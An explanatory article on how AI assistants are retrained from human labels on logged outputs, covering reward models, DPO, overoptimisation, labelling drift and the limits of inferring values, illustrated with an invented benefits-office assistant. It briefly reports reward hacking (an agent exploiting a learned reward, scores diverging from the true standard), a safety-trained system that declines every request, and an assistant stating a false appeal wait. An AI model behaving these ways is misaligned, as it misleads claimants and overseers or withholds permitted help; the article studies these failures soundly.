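# Learning an AI system's values from human labels on its logged outputs, and how those labels drift

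## How does the loop of logging, labelling and retraining work?

Companies that build AI assistants record what the assistants do, pay people to judge some of those records, and use the judgements to retrain the assistants. When the judgements concern honesty, fairness or harm, this is a way of changing the values that show in a system's answers. The general technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It exists because nobody knows how to write "be fair" as a formula for a computer to maximise. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers it effectively impossible to capture complex human values in one such formula, and adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

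Most of what developers have published about the loop concerns general helpfulness and safety. Much less has been published about ethical review of real decisions, so the example here is invented. A public benefits office runs an assistant that answers claimants and decides simple claims. Each month the office draws 500 stored decisions, and a team of ten reviewers labels each one acceptable or unacceptable for fairness (would another claimant in the same position have got the same treatment?) and for honesty (is what the assistant told the claimant true, including the reason it gave?). In one record, a woman whose working hours have dropped asks whether she keeps her housing supplement. The assistant refuses because a payslip is missing and tells her to wait thirty days before she appeals, although the rules let her appeal at once.

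### One turn of the loop

The developer picks the model and writes its standing instructions, but users decide what it has to answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT from its customers' requests, and they concede that they were implicitly aligning the model to what those customers found valuable. The customers came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

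Someone then decides what to store. A logged output includes the request, the system's answer or action, and sometimes more. Ouyang and colleagues used only requests from OpenAI's test page, where a recurring notice told customers that the company might train on their data. They also filtered personal information out of the training portion. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes similar filtering of logs from the consumer assistant Copilot and the exclusion of users who opted out. These rules are sensible, but they also bias the collection. If the claimants who most distrust the benefits office opt out most often, its reviewers will rarely see how the assistant treats them. And if the record lacks the woman's file, no reviewer can tell whether the missing payslip was the real reason.

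Developers often reuse only the request from the log and have reviewers label newly generated outputs. The InstructGPT reviewers, for example, ranked answers that OpenAI's models had generated for that purpose. The benefits office instead labels the decision that the claimant actually received. Both kinds of label can be used for training, but the office can learn how it has treated people only by labelling its actual decisions.

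Reviewers can label only some of the logged outputs, so someone has to choose a sample. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and took at most 200 requests per user. Microsoft AI collects more data where its model is weak. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, picked the cases on which several versions of their scoring model disagreed most, and found that in some tasks this worked worse than picking at random. A sample weighted towards problem cases may train a system efficiently, but it can't be used to estimate how common those problems are. The office therefore needs a random sample for its monthly score, even if it adds other cases for training.

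Reviewers then label the outputs, and each label records one reviewer's judgment. An absolute label rates a single output against a standard (as acceptable or unacceptable, or as 5 out of 7), while a comparison records which of two outputs the reviewer thinks is better. Ouyang and colleagues collected both. Their reviewers ranked four to nine answers to the same request, which gives a comparison for every pair, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on the rankings and keep ratings as side information. Christiano and colleagues had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But a comparison does not record whether either output is acceptable, so a reviewer can mark one of two unfair refusals as better without recording that both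 are unfair.

Every label depends on a labelling standard, which consists of the written instructions and the threshold that reviewers actually apply. OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed instructions, hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic instead largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At the benefits office, the lawyers might write the instructions, but the reviewers, with 500 files to get through, would still set much of the threshold.

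In retraining, the developer uses the labels to change the system. The developer can train the system directly to imitate answers that people wrote or approved. More commonly, the developer first uses the labels to train a separate reward model, which predicts how reviewers would score a new output. The system then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, reviewers ranked answers to about 33,000 requests, and the last stage of training used another 31,000 requests with no human labels. At that stage the system learns from predictions of reviewers' scores, and the developer decides how far to trust those predictions.

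Finally, the office installs the new version, claimants write to it, and the store fills with answers that earlier labels helped to shape. One technical reason to repeat the loop is that a reward model predicts well only for the kinds of output that reviewers have judged, and retraining moves the system away from those. When Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

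### Where the method came from

In the 2017 work, which did not involve language or ethics, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a game or a simulated robot and chose the one that better fitted a short description of the task. Each choice took three to five seconds. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 choices of their own, made in less than an hour. People judged under 1% of what the agents did, which made the approach practical for larger systems.

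InstructGPT applied the method to requests from real customers. Reviewers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the request, the rate of invented material fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the request included an instruction to be respectful, but the model did not improve on two standard tests of social bias. This is limited evidence that labelling may not make a system fairer, because the training labels put helpfulness to the user first and did not target bias.

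Bai and colleagues turned the procedure into a regular cycle. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and at each turn chose between two replies, picking the more helpful one in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when their job was to provoke bad behaviour. The first batch held 44,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 42,000 about harm. The second held 52,000 about helpfulness and 2,000 about harm, on replies that an early reward model (Anthropic's term is "preference model") had picked as the best of several. Then, for about five weeks, the team ran the full loop roughly once a week. Each time, they put the newest system in front of the crowdworkers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and then new systems. This stage produced 22,000 comparisons, all about helpfulness.

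Crowdworkers clearly preferred the systems that came out of the cycle, but those systems also had more data and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled test with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each, one taken entirely from the first batch and the other drawn equally from all three. Training on the mixed dataset gave better results. This is good evidence that fresh labels on better outputs help, although only a third of the mixed data came from the weekly stage. The test also covered only helpfulness, so it does not show that a weekly cycle makes a system more honest or less harmful.

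### Human labels beside AI judges and automatic checks

Human labels are now one signal among several, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown. He says companies buy human data from vendors, typically in weekly batches over a contract of about six weeks, with the first weeks spent on calibration. Consumer products also ask users to give answers a thumbs up or down, or to choose between two answers. Some developers train on those choices, and others use them only to compare models.

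Microsoft AI describes one such mixture in unusual detail, though there is no evidence that other developers weigh the parts in the same way. Its reward model learns only from labels by human annotators at several vendors. The company also uses AI judges, which are language models that grade an answer, usually against written criteria. Microsoft AI values them for speed, because a developer can rewrite the criteria without waiting for new human labels. Simple programs check requirements that code can verify, such as whether an answer stays under ten words.

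Humans are much less directly involved in labelling for honesty. The developer prepares a reference answer using automated search and verification, and an AI judge sorts each response by whether it is correct and how confident it sounds. Confident, correct answers get the highest reward, confident, wrong answers get the lowest, and declining to answer counts as neutral. Staff chose this ranking, but no reviewer has to look at the individual answers.

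If the safety judge flags an answer as breaking company policy, the answer receives the lowest possible reward, however good it is otherwise. Microsoft AI explains this rule by citing an audit in which the reward model still gave 87.8% of policy-breaking answers a score of 3 or more on a scale of 1 to 5. A score that accurately reflects what annotators like can therefore be a poor guide to what a policy forbids. However, the safety judge also classified which answers were policy-breaking, so the figure measures how far two automated scorers disagree and doesn't show which one a careful human would agree with.

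A benefits office could divide the work the same way. A program can check the amount of a payment or the length of an appeal period. An AI judge can compare the stated reason with the file. The reviewers would probably still decide whether a refusal was fair, at least where the rules leave room for discretion.

### Three uses of the same labels

The office can use its monthly labels to retrain the assistant, to measure how well it is doing, or to tell the public that it runs a fair and honest assistant. The third use goes from expressed values, the priorities that show in what the system says and does, to attributed values, the ones people say it holds. Developers regularly make such statements. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.8 "generally endorses its constitution", the document that sets out the character the company wants, with some reservations. Anthropic's *System Card*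 (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". Both statements rest on tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi asks whether an earlier model would have a property if it passed every test for it.

When the same labels are used for training, measurement and public statements, a mistake in the labels is hard to detect because it affects all three in the same way. Suppose the assistant falsely states that there is a thirty-day wait, and the reviewers believe it too. They label the statement honest, retraining makes the assistant repeat it more often, the measured honesty score rises, and the office publishes it.

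Bai and colleagues show a milder version with real data. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained systems against only one of the two. At first, both reward models' scores showed the same improvement. After roughly 150,000 training samples, the scores diverged, with the reward model used for training giving the higher ones, so part of the apparent gain was specific to that model. The second reward model is a weak check, as the team acknowledges, because the two may fail in the same way. Both halves came from the same crowdworkers, so a belief that all of them share would affect both.

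Keeping training and evaluation separate takes deliberate effort. Ouyang and colleagues tested on requests from customers who had supplied no training data, and brought in additional reviewers who had labelled none of it. They also put helpfulness first in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Separation can also fail through bookkeeping errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects its results on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. The company had reported scores on the public test set and said that it trained only on the public training set. Its training data had drawn on both, and it replaced the scores with ones from a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

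### Why two monthly scores can differ

Suppose reviewers call 90% of the office's sampled decisions fair in March and 84% in April. The assistant may have become less fair, perhaps because retraining taught it to refuse more briskly. This is behaviour drift, a change in the outputs the assistant gives for the same requests. Or the mix of requests may have changed, because a new rent law brought in many difficult claims while the assistant behaved as before. Or the reviewers may have changed. After a briefing in early April, they mark down any refusal without a full explanation, and would now reject some of the decisions they passed in March. This is labelling drift, a change over time in the label that the same output would get.

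All of these can change at once. During Anthropic's project the systems changed weekly. The pool of crowdworkers changed too, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved. They also suspect that experienced workers, whom they discouraged from repeating themselves, drifted towards more esoteric conversations, which would have changed the mix of requests. The gaps between some older models were smaller than in a previous study. Bai and colleagues attributed this mainly to a technical setting, but said that crowdworkers used to better systems might have come to expect more. Their workers did at least compare two systems side by side, in the same conversation and on the same day. The office's percentages lack that protection, because nobody in April looks at the March decisions again.

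## How does a label change the model?

Before the benefits office can retrain its assistant, it has to turn verdicts such as "unacceptable" into a number, called the reward, that training can increase. The mathematics is the same whatever reviewers judge, but the experiments concern the general quality of answers, not ethical review of logs, and most of them used a large model instead of human reviewers.

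### Rewards from absolute labels

Suppose 100 reviewers read the same refusal and 80 accept it. The developer trains a classifier, a model that reads a request and an output and estimates the probability p that a reviewer would accept the output. Training makes the classifier's cross-entropy as small as possible. Cross-entropy is a penalty for giving low probability to the labels that reviewers actually chose. For this refusal it is

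−80 ln p − 20 ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is smallest at p = 0.8, the share of reviewers who accepted. The developer can then use the log-odds of acceptance as the reward r:

r = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(80/20) = 1.39

An even split gives a reward of 0, and 20 acceptances out of 100 give −1.39. Each extra acceptance changes the reward more when the split is closer to unanimous. Going from 80 acceptances to 90 adds 0.81, while going from 90 to 99 adds 2.40. A classifier that fitted unanimous approval exactly would give an infinite reward.

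The office will rarely have 100 labels for one output. It may have one or two, so the classifier gets a value like 0.8 by pooling the labels on many refusals it treats as similar.

### Rewards from comparisons

For comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each output a reward and sets the probability that a reviewer prefers output A to output B at

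P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here exp is the exponential function, the inverse of ln, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1.39 gives 80%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to fit the rewards. The developer adds a final layer that produces a single number to a language model, then adjusts the model to minimise −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the labelled pairs.

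An absolute reward of 1.39 meant that 80% of reviewers accept the output, but a difference of 1.39 between the rewards for A and B means only that 80% prefer A to B.

Putting every output on a single scale also rules out circular preferences. If most reviewers prefer A to B and B to C, then under the model, most must also prefer A to C. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) object in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that people's preferences are sometimes circular, especially when a developer pools the choices of different groups. They also point out that fitted Bradley-Terry models predict only about 70% of choices correctly. This is weak evidence against the model, because people also disagree with each other. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from two good systems, two judges of the same pair agreed 65% of the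 time.

Ye and colleagues also tested an alternative, a model that reads both outputs together and predicts the winner without scoring either. With the larger of their two base models, it got 94.8% of reasoning items right, against 87.8% for Bradley-Terry. On safety items, the closest thing in the test to an ethical label, it got 89.5% right, against 87.7%. These results suggest that the single scale, though a simplification, reduces accuracy only slightly for safety labels.

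### How training uses the reward

If training simply maximised the reward, the assistant would end up giving whatever output scored highest, however strange. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the assistant as it was before this round of training. For a given request, write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives output y, and π(y) for the probability that the system in training gives it. Training looks for the π that maximises

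average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

with both averages taken over the outputs that the new system gives. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π₀. It is zero when the two systems behave identically and grows as they separate. β is a positive number that the developer chooses to set the price of moving away.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Define a new set of probabilities

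q(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Put this in place of r(y) in the objective, and π₀ cancels, leaving

β ln Z − β × (divergence of π from q)

Z does not depend on the system being trained. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the best possible π is q, which multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

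For two outputs, this means that training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the assistant gives two versions of a refusal equally often and no other answer, and the reward difference between them is 1.39:

| β | Odds of the better version multiplied by | How often the assistant then gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 53% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | 99.9999% |

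The labels barely change the assistant when β is large, but when β is small, an 80–20 split among reviewers can lead the assistant to almost always produce the output the majority preferred. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one of their experiments.

A very small β is risky even when the labels are sound. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) notes that a system that maximises only a safety reward tends to decline every request. An assistant at the benefits office could likewise avoid all false statements about appeal periods by never mentioning them. In practice, the training algorithm approaches q in small steps and usually stops before reaching it.

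### Training without a separate reward model

The rearranged formula, r(y) = β ln(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, also offers a shortcut. It expresses an output's reward through the probabilities of the best system. Z is impossible to compute in practice, because it adds up every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to one request. It therefore disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula:

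P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B)))

The developer then adjusts the assistant's own weights until this formula gives high probability to the choices reviewers made. At the start π equals π₀, so the formula assigns 50% to every choice. Each step makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger for pairs the current system ranks wrongly. The researchers found that a model can degenerate if the steps are not scaled this way.

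In the DPO paper's test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard algorithm for training against a separate reward model. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the tasks had nothing to do with ethics. The two methods have the same ideal solution if the Bradley-Terry model is right and there are enough comparisons, but real training runs can produce different models. This form of DPO also needs comparisons, and the benefits office has only absolute labels.

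The office could instead use supervised fine-tuning, training the assistant to reproduce outputs that reviewers approved. If the office samples outputs from the current assistant, keeps the approved ones and trains on them until the fit is perfect, each output's probability is multiplied by its approval rate. For two outputs with approval rates of 99% and 80%, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the better one by 99/80, or 1.24, while training on log-odds rewards with β = 1 multiplies them by about 25. Fine-tuning therefore discourages outputs that reviewers mostly reject but only slightly favours very good outputs over good ones. It makes no use of the rejected outputs beyond leaving them out. When Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a summarising model on preferred summaries alone, it did not improve significantly.

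### Only differences between outputs matter

Adding 5 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each output's weight in the formula for q and Z both grow by a factor of exp(5/β). The 5 also cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only a difference of rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the added constant can vary from one request to another without changing the best system. However, a badly centred reward can make a training run less stable.

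So training depends on how much better one answer scores than another answer to the same request, and a reward of 1.39 has no effect by itself. If every refusal the assistant might write to the woman with the missing payslip is unfair, training will make the least unfair one more common, and no term in the formula measures whether any of them meets the standard.

This is a problem for the office because it has labelled only one decision per claimant. Reviewers rejected the refusal with the false thirty-day wait, but no one has labelled the letter the assistant could have sent instead, telling her that she may appeal at once. The classifier has to estimate that letter's reward from labels on other claimants' cases, and training then uses the estimate as if a reviewer had given it.

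Reviewers can become stricter without teaching the assistant anything new. If every reward falls by the same amount on the log-odds scale, the monthly score drops but retraining produces the same assistant as before, so labelling drift changes the weights only where it is uneven. An equal drop in log-odds lowers approval rates by different amounts. For example, taking 0.98 off every reward lowers an approval rate of 80% to 60%, but one of 95% to 88%.

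### Outputs that no reviewer has seen

A reward model learns from tens of thousands of labelled outputs and then has to score almost anything the system might write. Xiong and colleagues point out that a fixed set of labels would have to cover the whole range of requests and answers to guarantee the best system, and that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Retraining can also move a system far from the outputs that reviewers judged. In Anthropic's 2022 project, according to Ye and colleagues, the trained system's answers became on average more than exp(25) times, or about 70 billion times, as likely as they had been at the start. This number is large partly because small changes in the probability of each word multiply over a long answer, but it still suggests that the original system would rarely have produced such answers for anyone to label.

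Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation, in which optimising a system against a reward model beyond some point makes its answers worse by the standard the reward model was supposed to predict. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a system against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

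Noise explains part of the gap. If the small model overrates some answers by chance, choosing the highest-scoring answers also selects for those mistakes. Under simple assumptions, though, noise would slow the improvement but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. If the longer answers in the training data were always better, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In their experiments, raising β only stopped the system earlier on the same curve, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

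DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found also fits DPO-type methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences.

More labels improve the model, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of ln M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. By that rule, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the best achievable improvement by only about a tenth. A developer who raises K much faster than ln M risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues checked the dependence on M using a gold model of 70 billion parameters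 and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for their smallest reward model. They have not yet tested the formula with human labels or by retraining a system. All their comparisons also came from one fixed model's outputs, so it is unclear how much better the office would do with labels on new outputs.

A reward model also needs a minimum number of labels. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The office labels 500 decisions a month, so a reward model trained on one month's labels might be close to useless. This is only a rough guide, because the office uses absolute labels and a narrower range of requests.

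### Why fresh labels help, and how far

Gao and colleagues worked out how much a developer should gain by collecting fresh labels as the system changes. Let d be the square root of the divergence between the trained system and the original one. For reinforcement learning they found that the gold score follows

R = d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score rises while d is small and falls once b ln d has grown large enough. Now split the same journey into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k and each with a new reward model trained on fresh labels. The total becomes

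R = d × (a − b ln d + b ln k)

The gain from relabelling over k rounds is b × d × ln k, so moving from one round to two helps as much as moving from two to four. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues had not tested either assumption over several rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling and training. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the system in training had 410 million, and the learned reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. In each round, the current system wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model on those choices and optimised the system against it, with a very small β of 0.0001. They ran nearly every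 set-up with eight random seeds and tested the results on 2,000 instructions not used in training.

They wanted to know what a developer should carry over from one round to the next. They trained the reward model on the latest comparisons only, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample from all rounds with the total size held constant. They then used the latest reward model, averaged the scores or the weights of all the reward models, or took the lowest score any of them gave. They started each round's training from the original system, the latest one, or a blend of the two most recent starting and end points.

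Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth whatever design choices the researchers made. With a single round of labels, the gold score fell below zero once the system moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, each restarted from the original system, the score was still positive at the same distance. Average scores did not capture all of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full spread of scores from the learned and gold models, the mismatch grew again in every round as the system moved away from the labelled outputs.

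Training on all the comparisons worked best. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the others, and the constant-size sample did only slightly better than the latest data alone. This suggests that most of the advantage came from the amount of data, not from old labels being especially informative. Combining reward models brought no clear benefit at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, averaging their scores or taking the lowest worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

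The results depended heavily on which system each round of training started from. Restarting from the original system each time was the most reliable choice, but it discarded any improvement from earlier rounds. When the researchers kept training the latest system, it over-optimised early and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Scores improved steadily with blending, but it could not fix the worst runs. A developer who retrains the live assistant every month is using the method that did worst here, although the experiment used tiny models and a much weaker penalty than many developers would use.

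The gold model also applied the same standard in all four rounds, which human reviewers may not do. If the office's reviewers have become stricter since last year, pooling all the labels gives the reward model more data but mixes two standards. This experiment could not measure the harm from mixing them.

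## What does an ethical label measure?

A label records one reviewer's answer to one question about one output. The benefits office could ask reviewers whether a refusal letter leaves out the reason for the decision, or whether it breaks the office's rule against unexplained refusals. If the rule forbids only leaving out the reason, both questions should get the same answer. In experiments, people answered the two kinds of question differently, and the difference carried over to models trained on their answers.

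### Judging a fact and judging a breach

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code listed three features, and anything with at least one of them violated the code. The meal policy, for example, ruled out meals with a lot of sugar, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. For each code, the researchers picked 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one feature could arguably be present.

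The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. One group said whether each of three features was present in an item and never saw the code. The researchers then applied the code to this group's answers, counting a breach whenever a person reported any of the features. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer. Each item received labels from twenty people in each group.

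Answers to the feature questions amounted to a breach more often than people found one when judging directly. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothes and comments. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals that people found hard to agree on, but on only 3.5% of the comments.

Counting any one of three features as a breach could inflate the total, because a single careless "yes" is enough. But the groups also differed on individual features, with people judging a breach reporting 11 of the 12 less often. Balagopalan and colleagues also tested other explanations. When they told a third group what the judgement was for (whether the meals were "healthy and wholesome", for instance), a significant gap remained. Neither asking about compliance instead of violation nor asking about the features before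 the breach made a significant difference.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone, whereas a wrong answer about a fact only misdescribes the world. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't obviously fit the pattern across the codes. The gap was largest for meals and dogs, where finding a breach seems less accusatory than it does for someone's clothes or comments. If the explanation is right, reviewers may be less lenient towards an AI system, since marking down its letter accuses nobody. The gap at the benefits office could therefore differ in size, and perhaps in direction.

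The researchers also trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against direct judgements of breach. Training on features made the models find too many breaches and reduced their accuracy about as much as adding 20–40% noise to the labels or throwing away 50–95% of the data. This test treats the direct judgements as correct, which makes sense if the aim is to reproduce how people apply a rule. An office that wanted its rules applied to the letter might prefer the stricter models trained on features.

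A count of letters without reasons is useful to the benefits office, but the office shouldn't use a formula to convert it into a fairness score. To learn which refusals its reviewers consider unfair, the office has to ask them. The result is also a reason to be careful with month-to-month comparisons, because a new label form could change the score while the assistant and the reviewers stay the same.

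### General verdicts, written rules and comparisons

The broadest question a developer can ask is whether something is right or wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, most described in a short phrase. Delphi's verdicts could change with context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On situations held back from training, it matched the crowdworkers' verdict 92.8% of the time.

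That score mainly measures how well Delphi had learned one collection of judgements. In the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), GPT-4 matched 79.5% of the judgements without being given any examples from the collection. The older GPT-3 went from 60.2% to 82.8% once its prompt included some examples, so it probably scored lower at first partly because it was unfamiliar with how the collection phrased and graded them. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples, which suggests that many of the verdicts were easy to predict. The judgements came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

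Delphi did much worse when the public chose the questions. It approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Visitors easily obtained racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Delphi's developers also acknowledged that it had trouble judging unlawful acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes their example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. A general verdict does little to help a developer with such failures, because it doesn't record which consideration decided it. If a reviewer at the benefits office marks the woman's refusal as "wrong", the label could refer to the missing payslip, the false thirty-day wait or the tone of the letter.

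DeepMind asked narrower questions when it built Sparrow, an experimental assistant that searched the web for evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) divides good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. The researchers showed each participant one rule, asked them to talk the assistant into breaking it, and then asked whether it had. A reward model learned to predict whether a person would report a breach of a given rule in a given conversation. In a separate task, participants picked the best of several replies, and other reward models learned from those choices. The researchers trained Sparrow on both kinds of score.

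After Sparrow was trained, participants trying to make it break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. People also preferred its replies to those of versions DeepMind had only prompted. Because the training combined several techniques, we can't tell from these results how much the separate rules contributed. The separate rules did let the researchers see which requirement had failed and test it further. But reviewers disagreed about whether some conversations broke a rule, and they often lacked the knowledge to check a claim against the evidence. The team called its rules incomplete and said they would need substantial expansion before real use.

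Sparrow also shows why labels on single outputs can miss unfairness. Glaese and colleagues found that training could improve rule-following while making some biases across groups worse. Their rules covered harm in an individual conversation, but such a bias may be visible only across many conversations. At the benefits office, each refusal might look reasonable to a reviewer reading one letter, even if the assistant asks one group of claimants for payslips far more often than another. To detect this, the office would have to compare matched cases or count decisions by group.

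Honesty is hard to label for a different reason. Glaese and colleagues named one of their goals "correct" instead of "honest" because their methods did not address honesty directly. A reviewer can check whether the thirty-day wait in the letter is real. To decide whether the assistant was dishonest, the reviewer may also need to know whether it had the right rule available and gave a different one, which the letter doesn't show.

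Comparisons may be more stable over time than scores, but they don't record the reason for a choice either. A reviewer who prefers another draft to the woman's refusal may like its clarity, politeness or correct appeal date, and the label would be the same in each case.

Developers now combine these approaches, as in the Microsoft AI system described earlier. AI judges make detailed questions much cheaper to ask, since they can check every rule on every output. But the distinction that Balagopalan and colleagues found still matters. If a developer asks an AI judge whether a letter contains certain features and combines the answers by formula, the result doesn't show that people would call the letter unfair.

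### From labels to values

Suppose reviewers approve every decision in which the benefits assistant declines to reveal personal data, and retraining makes such refusals more reliable. The labels would fit an assistant that values privacy, but they would also fit one that avoids anything for which someone might sue the office. As long as both aims lead to the same answer in every logged case, a reward model can fit the labels equally well with either.

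A claimant's request to send her own file to her adviser could show whether the assistant is protecting privacy or avoiding liability. An assistant concerned with privacy would have no reason to refuse, because she has asked for the disclosure, while one concerned with liability might refuse anyway. If the logs contain no such request, collecting ten times as many ordinary cases will not show which value the assistant holds, because the developer needs a case where the candidate values lead to different actions.

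This also affects retraining. Reviewers may have approved the refusals because they care about privacy, but the reward model can learn something closer to "never send a file". The error appears only when claimants ask for their own records. Even then, a refusal would not prove that the assistant puts liability first, because the assistant might prioritize privacy and have misread the claimant's consent.

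### Why behaviour alone cannot identify values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They were concerned with machines that try to infer what people want from what people do, but the mathematics applies to any agent. Write R for the agent's preferences, expressed as a score for each action in each situation. Write p for the planner, which is whatever turns those preferences into behaviour, including all the agent's mistakes and biases. The resulting behaviour, π, is

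p(R) = π

An observer sees π and has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the best possible evidence, in which the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Even then, any preferences at all can be made to fit. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. More generally, all of these combinations produce exactly the same behaviour:

| Preferences | How the agent acts on them |
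|---|---|
| A sensible set of aims | Pursues them, with some mistakes |
| The exact opposite of those aims | Pursues the opposite of whatever it prefers, with the same mistakes |
| None | Follows a fixed pattern of behaviour |
| To do exactly what it does | Takes the highest-scoring action each time |

Most people would dismiss everything below the first row as absurd, but Occam's razor, the principle of favouring the simplest explanation that fits, gives little reason to reject the last two rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the preferences and the planner. Any explanation that fits can be run to reproduce the behaviour, so a program that describes the behaviour need be little longer than the explanation itself. A few more lines turn that program into either of the explanations in the last two rows, so both are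 close to the shortest possible.

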